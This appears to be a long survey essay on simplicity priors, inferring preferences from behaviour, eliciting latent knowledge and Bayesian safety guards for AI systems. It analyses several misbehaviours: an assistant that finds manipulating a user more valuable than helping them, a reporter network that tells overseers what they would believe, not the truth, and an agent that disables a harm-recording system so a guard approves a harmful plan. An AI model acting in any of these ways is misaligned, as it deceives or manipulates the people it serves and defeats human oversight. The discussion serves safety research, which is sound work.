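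The proof shows that the agent must try everything over and over. Suppose it had endless opportunities to try some course of action but did so only finitely many times. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give the maximum reward forever after one more try. The agent would fall short of the optimum in that environment, which contradicts the guarantee. If each try carries a 1 percent risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 tries is about 0.7 percent. The paper therefore calls it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring.

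*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) is about safer ways to learn. Its agent can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or act, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that rewards change only gradually as situations become less familiar. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a single exploratory action taken without regard to familiarity can have an infinite expected loss. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret of an algorithm that explores only near the familiar situation tends to zero. But no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is far from the familiar one.

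An agent can also ask for help. Plaut and colleagues let it consult a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Even when mistakes can be irreversible, the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor tends to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks. This result requires that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Cohen and colleagues study an agent with a bounded horizon that explores only by letting a mentor act. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, but not that it does better. If the mentor in the example never departs from the policy that earns 0.5, the agent may never find out whether the alternative earns 1.

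## Inferring preferences from behaviour

An agent that never departs from its policy misses data that it could collect by exploring. Sometimes no data could settle the question, because the remaining hypotheses make the same predictions about everything that anyone could observe.

The standard example comes from Newtonian physics. Isaac Newton believed that the universe is at rest in absolute space, but his laws predict the same motions if everything in it drifts at one constant velocity. In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this into a family of rival theories, each combining Newton's laws with the claim that the solar system's center of gravity has a particular absolute velocity v. The theories contradict one another but all make the same predictions. Acuña examines them in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*.

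### Ranking predictors or ranking theories

A prior over predictors treats all these theories as one predictor, with a single description length.

A prior over the theories still ranks them by the number of bits needed to state the velocity v. Suppose Newton's laws take 300 bits, and the code for v is a 0 for rest, or a 1 followed by 60 bits for one of 2^60 other velocities, or drifts. Rest then takes 301 bits and each drift takes 361, so the prior favors rest over any particular drift by 2^60 to 1. But the 2^60 drifts together have weight 2^60 × 2^(-361) = 2^(-301), the same as rest. The prior therefore gives rest a probability of exactly 1/2, and no measurement can change that.

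This probability comes entirely from the code. Someone who used the single 0 for a drift of 30 kilometers per second in some direction would give that drift a probability of 1/2 instead. In the ten-zeros example, a badly chosen language eventually added to its user's log loss. Here, both people will always make the same forecasts and have the same losses, so experience cannot correct either of them.

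Merging the theories does not change the forecasts. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that every Solomonoff prior is also a weighted average over predictors. They split each program into a part that specifies a machine and a part that serves as the machine's input, then add up the weights, so the weights of programs that make the same forecasts are combined. In the example, rest and all the drifts together have weight 2^(-300), the same weight the laws would have in a language that required no statement about velocity.

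*Don't choose theories* (2017) points out that two programs may differ only in the seed of a random number generator. They represent the same theory, but the Solomonoff prior counts them separately, so a program's weight is not the probability of a theory.

Many philosophers would drop the velocity claim. Acuña calls it superfluous because no prediction depends on it, and notes that a later formulation, neo-Newtonian space-time, removes it. In that formulation, whether two events happen in the same place is defined only if they happen at the same time, so absolute velocity has no meaning, though absolute acceleration still does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* adds that someone who believed in the wrong velocity would still be right about most of the theory. Norton (2003) considers it self-defeating to argue for underdetermination by presenting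 such pairs of theories, since theories that are easily shown to be equivalent may be one theory in two formulations.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that philosophers exaggerate the importance of equivalent theories. They reasoned that new instruments may one day distinguish theories that now seem equivalent, and that a theory can gain support from a more general one that implies it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Earman objected in 1993 that this understates the problem, and gave two examples that are harder to dismiss than the velocity claim. In one, curved space-time replaces Newton's gravitational field. In the other, general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that even observers who lived forever could not tell apart.

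We can drop the unobservable part if we want only forecasts, but not if we need that part itself, such as what a person wants or a fact that people ask an AI system to report but can never check.

### A planner and a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what someone wants from what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a preference for short descriptions makes this possible when the person is not fully rational.

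Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. If π is the person's actual policy, a pair (p, R) is compatible with it when p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more observation cannot teach the observer anything.

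Without a prior, behaviour does not restrict the reward at all, because for any reward function, some planner turns it into π. An assistant that doesn't know the reward also has no safe choice. Everitt and colleagues had already proved that whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann relate this to Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

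Suppose a person goes running every morning and smokes every evening. Most of us would say that they want to be healthy but give in to a craving at night. Three much cruder explanations also fit:

| Explanation | Reward for the person's actual choice | Reward for any other choice | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| wants whatever they do | 1 | 0 | picks the highest reward |
| wants the opposite | −1 | 0 | picks the lowest reward |
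| wants nothing | 0 | 0 | runs and smokes, whatever the reward |

In the first row, running and smoking have the highest reward, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. In the second, they have the lowest reward, and the planner picks the action with the lowest. In the last, the planner ignores the reward. Each pair reproduces the person's behaviour in every situation, and the same construction works for any policy. The planners in the paper consider only the immediate reward, but a fully rational planner would make the same choices in the first row, because they earn the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

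An assistant that believed the first explanation would help the person keep smoking. One that believed the second would try to stop them from both smoking and running, and one that believed the last would have no reason to do anything.

### Why these explanations are short

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are almost as short as the shortest compatible pair. Let K be the length of that shortest pair. A program can contain the pair and apply its planner to its reward to obtain π. It then needs only a few more instructions, such as "give 1 to the action that π picks and 0 to the rest" and "choose the action with the highest reward", to build a degenerate pair. If these instructions take at most c bits, every degenerate pair takes at most K + c bits. The constant c depends on the language but not on the person. In most programming languages, each step needs only a short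 piece of code.

A similar argument applies to the opposite of any explanation. Given a pair (p, R), we can reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that reverses the signs back before planning as p would, which gives the same policy. The intended pair, meaning the one most people would accept, therefore differs in length from its opposite by at most c bits. If c is 5, the odds between "wants to be healthy" and "wants to be unhealthy, and plans backward" are at most 32 to 1 in either direction.

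If the intended pair takes 200 more bits to describe than the degenerate pair "wants whatever they do", its relative weight is 2^(-200), or about 6 × 10^(-61). The person's behaviour cannot change these odds, even in new situations, because both pairs always predict the same choice. In the truth-table experiments, by contrast, each additional row eliminated half of the remaining functions.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Penalizing running time has little effect on "wants nothing", whose planner runs about as fast as π itself. A planner that searches for the highest reward might have to run π once for every possible action. But if it has access to the program for the reward, it can detect that the reward is "1 for whatever π picks" and run π only once.

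Limiting only the reward's length would still allow "wants nothing", and limiting only the planner's length would still allow the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to have similar lengths would exclude all three, but it would still allow a mixture that uses "wants nothing" in some situations and "wants whatever they do" in the rest.

The theorem depends on the language. As the paper concedes, it fails in a language designed to make the intended pair short and every other pair extremely long. But the designer would already have to know the intended pair.

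### How long is the intended explanation?

The paper gives three arguments, but no proof, for its conjecture that the intended pair is much longer than the degenerate ones.

- Human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to specify the size of every such effect.
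- Judgments about rationality vary. A study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people can change their answers about their own values when the questions come in a different order. A particular intended pair therefore also carries information about who is judging.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour for a long time, without success.

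Critics accept the theorem but find these arguments weak. The arguments show that the intended pair is long, but a degenerate pair must be long too, because it contains a program for all of the person's behaviour. The arguments would need to show that the intended pair is longer than the shortest program for that behaviour. If people have something like a planner and a reward in their heads, the shortest program may work by running that planner on that reward. The degenerate pairs would then contain the intended pair plus some extra instructions.

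The critics add that the same reasoning would undermine physics. One can also split the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws in degenerate ways, such as an empty beginning and a law that lists every later event. Physicists have also long searched for a complete theory without finding one, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

A standard identity of algorithmic information theory makes the disagreement more precise. Up to a constant,

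length of the intended pair = length of the shortest program for π + bits needed to find the pair, given that program.

The last term is only a few bits if the shortest program consists of a recognizable planner and reward. It could well be 200 bits if the program simulates a network of neurons, because the term then has to cover a rule for deciding which activity counts as wanting something and which as making a mistake.

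Defenders of the paper think such a rule is long. The intended pair determines how far each of the person's choices falls short of the best one, in every situation. Under the degenerate pairs, this shortfall is the same everywhere. It is zero in two of them and one point per step in "wants the opposite". The intended pair therefore yields complicated information about human error that the degenerate pairs do not, and it must be longer than they are unless a short rule can derive that information from behaviour.

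The identity also shows that the intended pair can be any number of bits longer than a degenerate pair, but at most about c bits shorter. Suppose the intended pair is the shortest, and the three degenerate pairs and the intended pair's opposite are each 5 bits longer. Its probability is then 1/(1 + 4/32), or 0.89, and it remains 0.89 however long we watch. There may be many other variants, such as pairs that classify one minor habit as a mistake instead of a preference. A thousand of them, each 8 bits longer than the intended pair, would together have almost four times its probability.

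The comparison with physics holds only in part. Any split between laws and initial conditions that reproduces the data is good enough for prediction, as is any planner and reward compatible with a person's behaviour. Physicists need the correct split when they ask what would have happened under other conditions, but people who want to help someone need the correct split between planner and reward from the start. In contrast to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's approach, *preferences as an instinctive stance* assigns preferences to people in order to satisfy them, not to predict behaviour better.

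### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Observing behaviour alone cannot justify these assumptions. People must already rely on them, because they constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and they often agree, even though the theorem applies to them too.

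One such assumption might be that paying more because of an irrelevant number is a mistake, while paying more for better chocolate is not. In the example with the 200-bit gap, the assumptions would have to shorten the intended pair by more than 200 bits relative to its rivals, or exclude the rivals. Excluding the three degenerate pairs by name takes few bits, but still allows mixtures of them that are almost as short.

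Another possibility is to examine what goes on in the person's mind. In the paper's example, Alice holds a full house in a poker game against Bob. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the probabilities of the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. Both explanations fit her call, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

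Alice's algorithm could show whether she wants money or wants Bob to win. If it computes her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she seems to want money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls when that chance is below one half, she seems to want him to win. The algorithm is evidence beyond her behaviour, so it can change the odds between the two explanations. But we would need to know what its parts represent, and for a human brain this would again require assumptions.

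Even a small probability for a wrong explanation can matter if the assistant can change the person. Suppose helping someone as they are scores 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. Manipulating them into pursuing some easy goal would score 0.499 by their original reward, but 1 if the new goal counts as what they really want. If the assistant gives a probability of 0.01 to the view that the new goal counts, manipulation has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.499 = 0.504, so the assistant prefers it.

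### What remains open when the planner is known

Most practical methods avoid the problem by assuming a planner. A common choice is a "noisily rational" planner, which picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so it picks better actions more often. Researchers can then ask how far behaviour determines the reward.

It still does not determine it completely. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the reward "partially identifiable", because several reward functions can fit even unlimited data. One reason is potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), and replace the reward for moving from s to s' by

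R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where a is the action and γ is the discount factor. If Φ is 10 for the office and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9, entering the office earns an extra 9. Leaving at the next step costs 10, which is worth 9 at the time of entry, so the changes cancel. Over an endless path, only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every path from the same start changes by the same amount, and the best choices do not change.

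This is essentially the only ambiguity when behaviour is noisily rational, the environment is known, and rewards depend only on states and actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to papers from 2002 and 2021. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to very general sets of states and actions, and adds that rewards can also differ in any way on cases the person's behaviour has zero probability of reaching.

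*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the ambiguity arises because behaviour depends only on differences in value between the actions available in a state. Researchers can add a constraint that selects one of the rewards that fit, but the constraint does not come from the data. One reward that always fits is the logarithm of the person's own choice probabilities. If they choose tea 80 percent of the time and coffee 20 percent, the rewards are ln 0.8 = −0.22 and ln 0.2 = −1.61, and a noisily rational planner with these rewards chooses tea and coffee at the same rates. This is a noisy version of "wants whatever they do", and knowing the planner does not rule it out.

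Skalse and colleagues call the ambiguity harmless if all the rewards that fit the behaviour lead to the same result in the intended application. A change in the environment can make it harmful. Suppose someone can toss a fair coin or take a guaranteed reward of 6, and they take the 6. This choice fits a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, which averages 5, and also fits a reward of 5 for either side. If the coin later lands heads 90 percent of the time, the toss is worth 9 on average under the first reward and still 5 under the second, so tossing is the better action under the first and taking the 6 is better under the second.

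*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a reward learned from behaviour in environments with sufficiently different dynamics is guaranteed to transfer to new environments, even if the exact reward remains unknown. But this does not solve the problem of an unknown planner, because the degenerate pairs of planner and reward reproduce the behaviour in every environment.

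The person's beliefs may also be unknown. Someone who carries an umbrella may expect rain or may like umbrellas. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from rewards to an agent's whole model of the world, and examines which actions in a new situation are consistent with everything the agent has done so far.

A learner can also be cautious when several rewards fit the behaviour. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), most existing methods pick one of them arbitrarily and act as if it were true. The paper instead chooses the reward that minimizes the largest possible loss, even if that reward is not one that fits. If the true reward for some action is either 0 or 10, an estimate of 5 is off by 5 at most, while an estimate of 0 or 10 could be off by 10. This caution helps little when a reward and its exact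 opposite both remain possible, because an assistant loses under one whatever it gains under the other.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (October 2026) studies players who respond to one another. It aims to find a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as a player's true reward, rather than to recover the true reward exactly. Even this weaker goal can be impossible when the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies. The analysis assumes that some of the players act at least approximately optimally, so it too starts with an assumption about the planner.

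## Questions whose true answers are never observed

A person's behaviour cannot reveal which pair of planner and reward produced it. A similar problem arises when people ask an AI system about facts they cannot check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, described it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). Latent knowledge is information a system uses in its calculations but does not state in its outputs.

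The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a vault that holds a diamond. A network forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of events. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast that image, the network may have to represent the theft, but people who see only the image will think the diamond is safe.

One could train a second network, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" from the first network's internal state. People would train it on cases where they can check the answer. At least two rules fit such data perfectly:

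- The direct translator finds the part of the internal state that represents the diamond and reports what it represents.
- The human simulator works out what a person looking at the camera image would believe and reports that.

The two rules disagree only when a person would be wrong. The researchers who planted shortcuts in arithmetic could expose those shortcuts with new test cases because they knew the right answers. Here, nobody can label the cases where the rules disagree, so the rules keep their prior odds of 2^(L2-L1).

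### Which reporter is shorter

Both reporters can use the forecasting network, so what counts is how many further bits each one needs. The translator needs a definition of "the diamond is in the vault" in terms of the network's internal variables. The simulator needs a description of what a person would see and how they would reason about it. With made-up lengths:

| | Small network | Large network | Large network that also models people |
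|---|---|---|---|
| translator | 100 | 600 | 600 |
| simulator | 400 | 400 | 60 |
| favored by | 300 bits, translator | 200 bits, simulator | 540 bits, simulator |

A small network may have a variable that closely matches the diamond's location. A larger one may predict the image using concepts that people lack, so translating them into human terms takes more bits. The simulator's description does not grow in the same way, because the person it simulates stays the same. If the network already predicts how people react to images, the simulator may need little more than a pointer to that part of the network.

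Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore doubt that a length penalty would reliably favor the translator. They reject a training method if they can describe a plausible situation in which it produces the simulator, so their argument does not show that the simulator is usually shorter. If large networks tend to form concepts close to human ones, the first column may describe those networks better than the second.

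A penalty on running time has a similar weakness. It favors the translator when the network has already computed where the diamond is and the simulator would have to repeat a person's reasoning. But translating from very unfamiliar concepts could take longer than imitating that reasoning.

Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and are fooled in 20 of them. A translator that allows for random errors at this rate has a total log loss of about 208 bits, while a simulator that predicts the mistakes has none. The simulator can then be 200 bits longer than the translator and still have more posterior weight, even though it is the wrong reporter. Its advantage grows with more data of this kind. With 20,000 cases and the same error rate, it can be 400 bits longer.

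### A prior that people endorse

In *Learning the Prior* (2020), Christiano suggested replacing the prior that a network's design and training imply with one that people endorse. The method searches for a text z that describes how some part of the world works. People judge how plausible z is and how well it explains the labeled examples. The best text has the highest value of

log2(prior probability of z) + sum over examples of log2(probability of the label, given the input and z),

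where both probabilities are human judgments. People then use the text to answer new questions.

In the earlier example of colored digits, the color rule took 50 bits and the shape rule 200. If both fit every training image, a prior based on those lengths favors color by 2^150 to 1. People know that a digit's color does not change its value, so they might favor shape by 1,000 to 1. They would then label new digits by shape.

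A network would still answer most of the questions by predicting what people who had read the text would say. People can check a random sample of its predictions on the new questions, so the network never has to extend a rule to a kind of question that was missing from its training.

To match a large network's forecasts, the text would have to contain much of what the network has learned. It would be so long that people would need AI systems to help them write and judge it. Some of the network's information may be impossible to put into readable text.

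The endorsed prior in this example is equivalent to a description language in which the shape rule is about 10 bits shorter than the color rule. As in Solomonoff's later view, the language encodes what people already know, and if they are wrong about two hypotheses that fit the data equally well, further data will not correct the error.

### Separating claims from facts

Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate the probability of statements without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) outlines it with a length-based prior and leaves open which description language to use. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) partly formalizes it.

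The 2026 version starts from a vast set of statements in ordinary language, mathematics and code, each either true or false. A causal model is a program that gives each statement a mechanism, which uses the statement's causes and some random bits to compute whether it is true. Shorter causal models get more prior weight, and a neural network learns to approximate the posterior's predictions.

In the data, only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements count as facts. Everything else is a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society has stated that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 meters per second squared. The record is true because the society did say this, even though the claim is false.

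For every recorded claim X, the system must also treat the statement "X is true" as a possible cause of the record. This statement is a latent variable, meaning its value is not in the data. During training, the network must assign it a probability and use that probability to explain what people said. A user can then ask whether X is true rather than what people would say about it.

A shared cause can make the data much shorter to describe. Suppose 100 sources answer the same yes-or-no question and 90 of them agree. Recording the answers separately takes 100 bits. With a variable for the true answer, it takes about 48 bits, one for the variable and about 47 to record which sources were wrong.

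But a variable that means "most people believe X" would save just as many bits as one that means "X is true", and it would turn the system into a human simulator. The two meanings give different answers when a measurement contradicts a common belief. Bengio and colleagues argue that one consistent meaning for "X is true" will compress measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictions better than a hidden second meaning, which would need extra bits.

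Suppose the hidden meaning is "true where someone has measured it, and commonly believed everywhere else". If describing the exception takes 15 more bits, the prior favors the intended meaning, "true", by about 32,768 to 1. This ratio comes from the choice of language, as the ratio favoring "always 0" did in Plain, and data cannot change it because the two meanings differ only on questions nobody has measured. The paper therefore lists the intended reading among its assumptions and proposes tests that compare answers about a claim with answers about who made it.

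### What the accuracy results cover

The accuracy results also assume that, with enough computation, the network comes close to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face. This implies that unjustified confidence becomes rare. For example, the network will seldom give a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior gives it less than 0.9. For observable statements whose truth follows from the data, the network also approaches the probabilities that a posterior with unlimited data would give.

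A person's intentions, thoughts and beliefs count as unobservable, and the paper offers an informal argument about them instead of a theorem. It may be impossible to observe whether someone lied, but "the posterior probability that they lied is below 0.1" is a mathematical statement with a definite answer once the prior and the data are fixed. If the network's error is at most 0.02, an estimate below 0.08 shows that the statement is true.

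The guarantee applies to the posterior, which can be wrong about whether someone lied. Suppose a witness gave a false account, and two causal models explain everything on record equally well. In one the witness lied, and in the other they were mistaken. If the first model is 2 bits shorter, the posterior probability of a lie is 0.8, and a well-trained network will output that. In a description language where the second model is 2 bits shorter, an equally well-trained network will output 0.2. Both networks meet the paper's standard of honesty, which requires only that they report the posterior faithfully.

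### The safety theorem

The safety argument starts from the rule that training must never reward the network for the effects its answers have in the world. A guard then checks each answer before release and withholds it if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm by too much.

A network is dangerous, in the paper's definition, if using it behind this guard would still raise the log-odds of the harm above a chosen limit. Bengio and colleagues divide all possible networks into bands with nearly equal training loss. They prove that

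probability that training produces a dangerous network ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. The proof averages over the bands. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

Nobody can compute C or R directly, so the conclusion depends on the argument that both are small. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users by getting 100 unsafe replies to each of them past the guard, or 10,000 replies in total. If one network in a hundred made any given error and the errors were independent, the share of dangerous networks would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(-20,000). The paper gives this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

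Errors with a common cause could be far more frequent. A single change, such as "halve every estimate of harm", can cause 10,000 errors and might take only 30 bits to describe. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that dangerous networks may be much less rare if the relevant errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so a network that copies the posterior perfectly counts as safe even if those estimates miss a hazard. A further assumption is that the posterior's own guarded answers are safe enough.

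The 2025 outline also argues that a hypothesis with hidden goals would have a much lower prior weight, because it needs extra instructions to describe an agent. Xu's simulated inhabitants would avoid this penalty, because their goals are not written into the program. The 2026 paper adds that a posterior that gave significant weight to a malicious agent would also predict the harm it does, which would make the guard more cautious. This argument works for an agent inside the world that a theory describes, but in Xu's scenario the inhabitants control the theory's answers, including its answer about harm.

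Bengio and colleagues say they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A network could contain information that never appears in its verbal output, and an optimizing process inside it could produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They also specify what the step separating claims from facts must achieve, but they give no algorithm for it.

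### A floor under the true theory

A guard can also avoid relying on the most probable theory. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If that member is in the minority, a vote can approve a harmful action. Deferring to the most worried member is safe, but some members' theories are so implausible that the committee should be able to ignore them. Which theories it can safely ignore depends on how implausible the correct one can come to look.

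Let w be the prior weight of the true theory. By Bayes' rule,

1 / (posterior weight of the truth) = (1/w) × P_mix(data) / P_true(data),

where P_mix is the mixture's probability for the data and P_true is the true theory's. Each new observation z multiplies the right side by P_mix(z)/P_true(z), with both probabilities based on the data so far. Since the true theory generates z, the expected value of this factor is

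sum over z of P_true(z) × P_mix(z) / P_true(z) = sum over z of P_mix(z) ≤ 1,

where the sums cover the observations that the true theory allows. The inverse of the posterior weight therefore never rises on average.

A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a stock whose expected price never rises. If the price had more than a 1 percent chance of reaching 100 times its starting value, people could make an expected profit by buying at the start and selling if it got there.

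So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight w. For a 20-bit theory and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.01 × 2^(-20), or about 10^(-8). The bound requires only that the true theory be among those considered. It holds for any number of rival theories, and for data that depend on earlier data or on an agent's actions. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and no two theories give the same distribution, the true theory's posterior weight tends to 1.

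The floor gives an upper bound on the probability of harm. The guard uses every theory whose posterior weight is at least δ × w, and estimates the risk of a proposed action as the highest probability of harm that any of these theories assigns to it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among them, so the true risk never exceeds the estimate. The paper's version keeps a slightly larger set. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it, with α below δ × w.

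### How caution grows with the length of the truth

A longer truth has a lower floor, so the guard must heed more theories. Suppose one theory fits all the data, has nearly all the posterior weight, and calls a proposed action safe. A rival makes the same predictions but adds that this one action will cause a disaster. If the exception takes e bits, the rival's posterior weight is about 2^(-e). For a truth of L bits and δ = 0.01, the guard heeds the rival if

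2^(-e) ≥ 0.01 × 2^(-L), or e ≤ L + 6.6.

| Length of the truth | Floor | Longest exception the guard heeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10^(-8) | 26 bits |
| 40 bits | 9 × 10^(-15) | 46 bits |
| 100 bits | 8 × 10^(-33) | 106 bits |

If an exception for a new action takes 30 bits, a guard set for a 20-bit truth ignores it, while one set for a 40-bit truth refuses the action. The second guard also refuses every other untried action that an exception of 46 bits or fewer can single out. Experience rules out such exceptions only for actions that someone has taken. A guard that averaged over theories would put the added risk at 2^(-30), or about one in a billion, and allow the action.

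The guard's designers also don't know L. If they assume 20 bits and the true predictor takes 40 to describe, the guarantee doesn't apply. If they allow for 100 bits to be safe, the guard may refuse almost everything.

Bengio and colleagues observed this trade-off in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. A hidden string of ten bits determined the average rewards, so there were 1,024 equally probable theories, and specifying the true one took 10 bits. For δ = 0.01, the theorem requires α to be below about 10^(-5).

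Over 10,000 episodes, guards with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. Guards with α close to 1 rarely intervened, and the agent died often. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of a guard that averages over theories. With high values of α, the estimates still exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer actions. They were usually too low for actions with a true risk of one half.

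No one yet knows whether this excess caution can be limited. The paper suggests using a mentor to demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would rule out false alarms about the mentor's actions.

### Harm and recorded harm

The guard's theories must also define harm, which raises the problem of the two reporters again. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records harm. As long as the records are correct, the two make the same predictions and keep their prior odds. If the recording system fails, the data match the second theory's predictions, and the first loses weight even though it describes what people care about. The floor does not protect the first theory in this case, because the proof requires the protected theory to be the one that generates the data.

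Suppose "recorded harm" is 5 bits shorter than "harm", which gives odds of 32 to 1 in its favor. An agent proposes to disable the recording system and then do something harmful. The "recorded harm" theory gives this plan a probability of harm of 0, and the "harm" theory gives it 1. A guard that takes the weighted average gets 1/33, or about 0.03, and approves the plan if its limit is 0.05. A guard that requires the probability to be below the limit under both theories rejects the plan.

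This protects the records only if tampering with them counts as harm under the first theory and that theory is still above the floor. Bengio and colleagues show that both conditions can hold until the first failure, so an AI system could try to prevent that failure.

### Choosing without ranking the theories

Both kinds of guard use prior weights, one to average over theories and the other to decide which ones to ignore. The economist Charles Manski rejects the idea that simplicity can supply these weights. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he writes that he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and that discussions of Occam's razor have not shown that choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to good decisions.

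He recommends partial identification, which reports every answer that is consistent with the data and with well-supported assumptions. Suppose 80 percent of people answer a survey, and half of them say yes. The share of the whole population that would say yes is between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the views of those who didn't answer. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range.

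Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that recent American election polls commonly have response rates below 2 percent. If 2 percent of the people contacted respond and half of them favor a candidate, the data alone are consistent with any level of support from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers often assume that the people who did not answer resemble those who did, which gives exactly 50 percent. This is a short hypothesis, but Manski considers it rarely credible outside ideal experiments.

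Further assumptions can narrow the range. In one of Manski's examples, three doctors' records limit the survival rate of their patients under a treatment to 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.6 and 0.5–1, respectively. If the rate is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges but are less credible.

Dominitz and Manski make the same criticism of Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which weights environments by description length. They object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it in very different ways. A length-based prior defines simplicity exactly, but only for a given language. Their objection to choosing one hypothesis out of many applies to the shortest-fit rule but not to the mixture, which keeps all the hypotheses.

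The mixture's usual defense is also weak here because it relies on a bound on total log loss, and a forecast's log loss can't be measured if nobody learns the answer. For example, two forecasters who disagree about what non-respondents think can have identical records on every question they can check.

A decision maker first removes every dominated action. An action is dominated if some alternative does at least as well under every surviving theory and better under at least one. No single method is best for choosing among the rest. Manski favors minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest regret across the surviving theories is smallest. An action's regret under a theory is how far its result falls short of the best available result under that theory.

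He often uses the choice between treating a patient aggressively and only monitoring them. With made-up scores for the patient's welfare:

| | If the illness would develop | If it would not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| aggressive treatment | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| monitoring | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| half a dose | 35 | 45 | 45 |

Half a dose is dominated. Minimax regret picks monitoring, because the most it can lose compared with the best choice is 10. A guard based only on the worst outcome picks aggressive treatment, which never scores below 50. A length-based mixture picks aggressive treatment if the theory that the illness would develop is more than 2 bits shorter than its rival, and monitoring if the margin is smaller or the rival is shorter. Changing the description language can therefore reverse the mixture's choice but not the minimax regret choice.

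Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio have applied the rule to climate policy. Several dozen groups run different climate models, and past data do not show which is best. Researchers usually average the forecasts, partly because the averaged forecast often has a smaller error than the models' average error. But with squared errors this follows algebraically for any set of forecasts, so it is not evidence that the models are good. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio instead treat each credible model as possibly correct and choose the policy whose largest regret across those models is smallest.

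Minimax regret needs a limit on which theories to include. Suppose we add one theory in which aggressive treatment scores 0 and monitoring scores 100, and another in which the scores are reversed. The largest regret is then 100 for both actions, so the two actions tie under the rule. A universal language contains programs for theories like these, with exceptions that no past data rule out.

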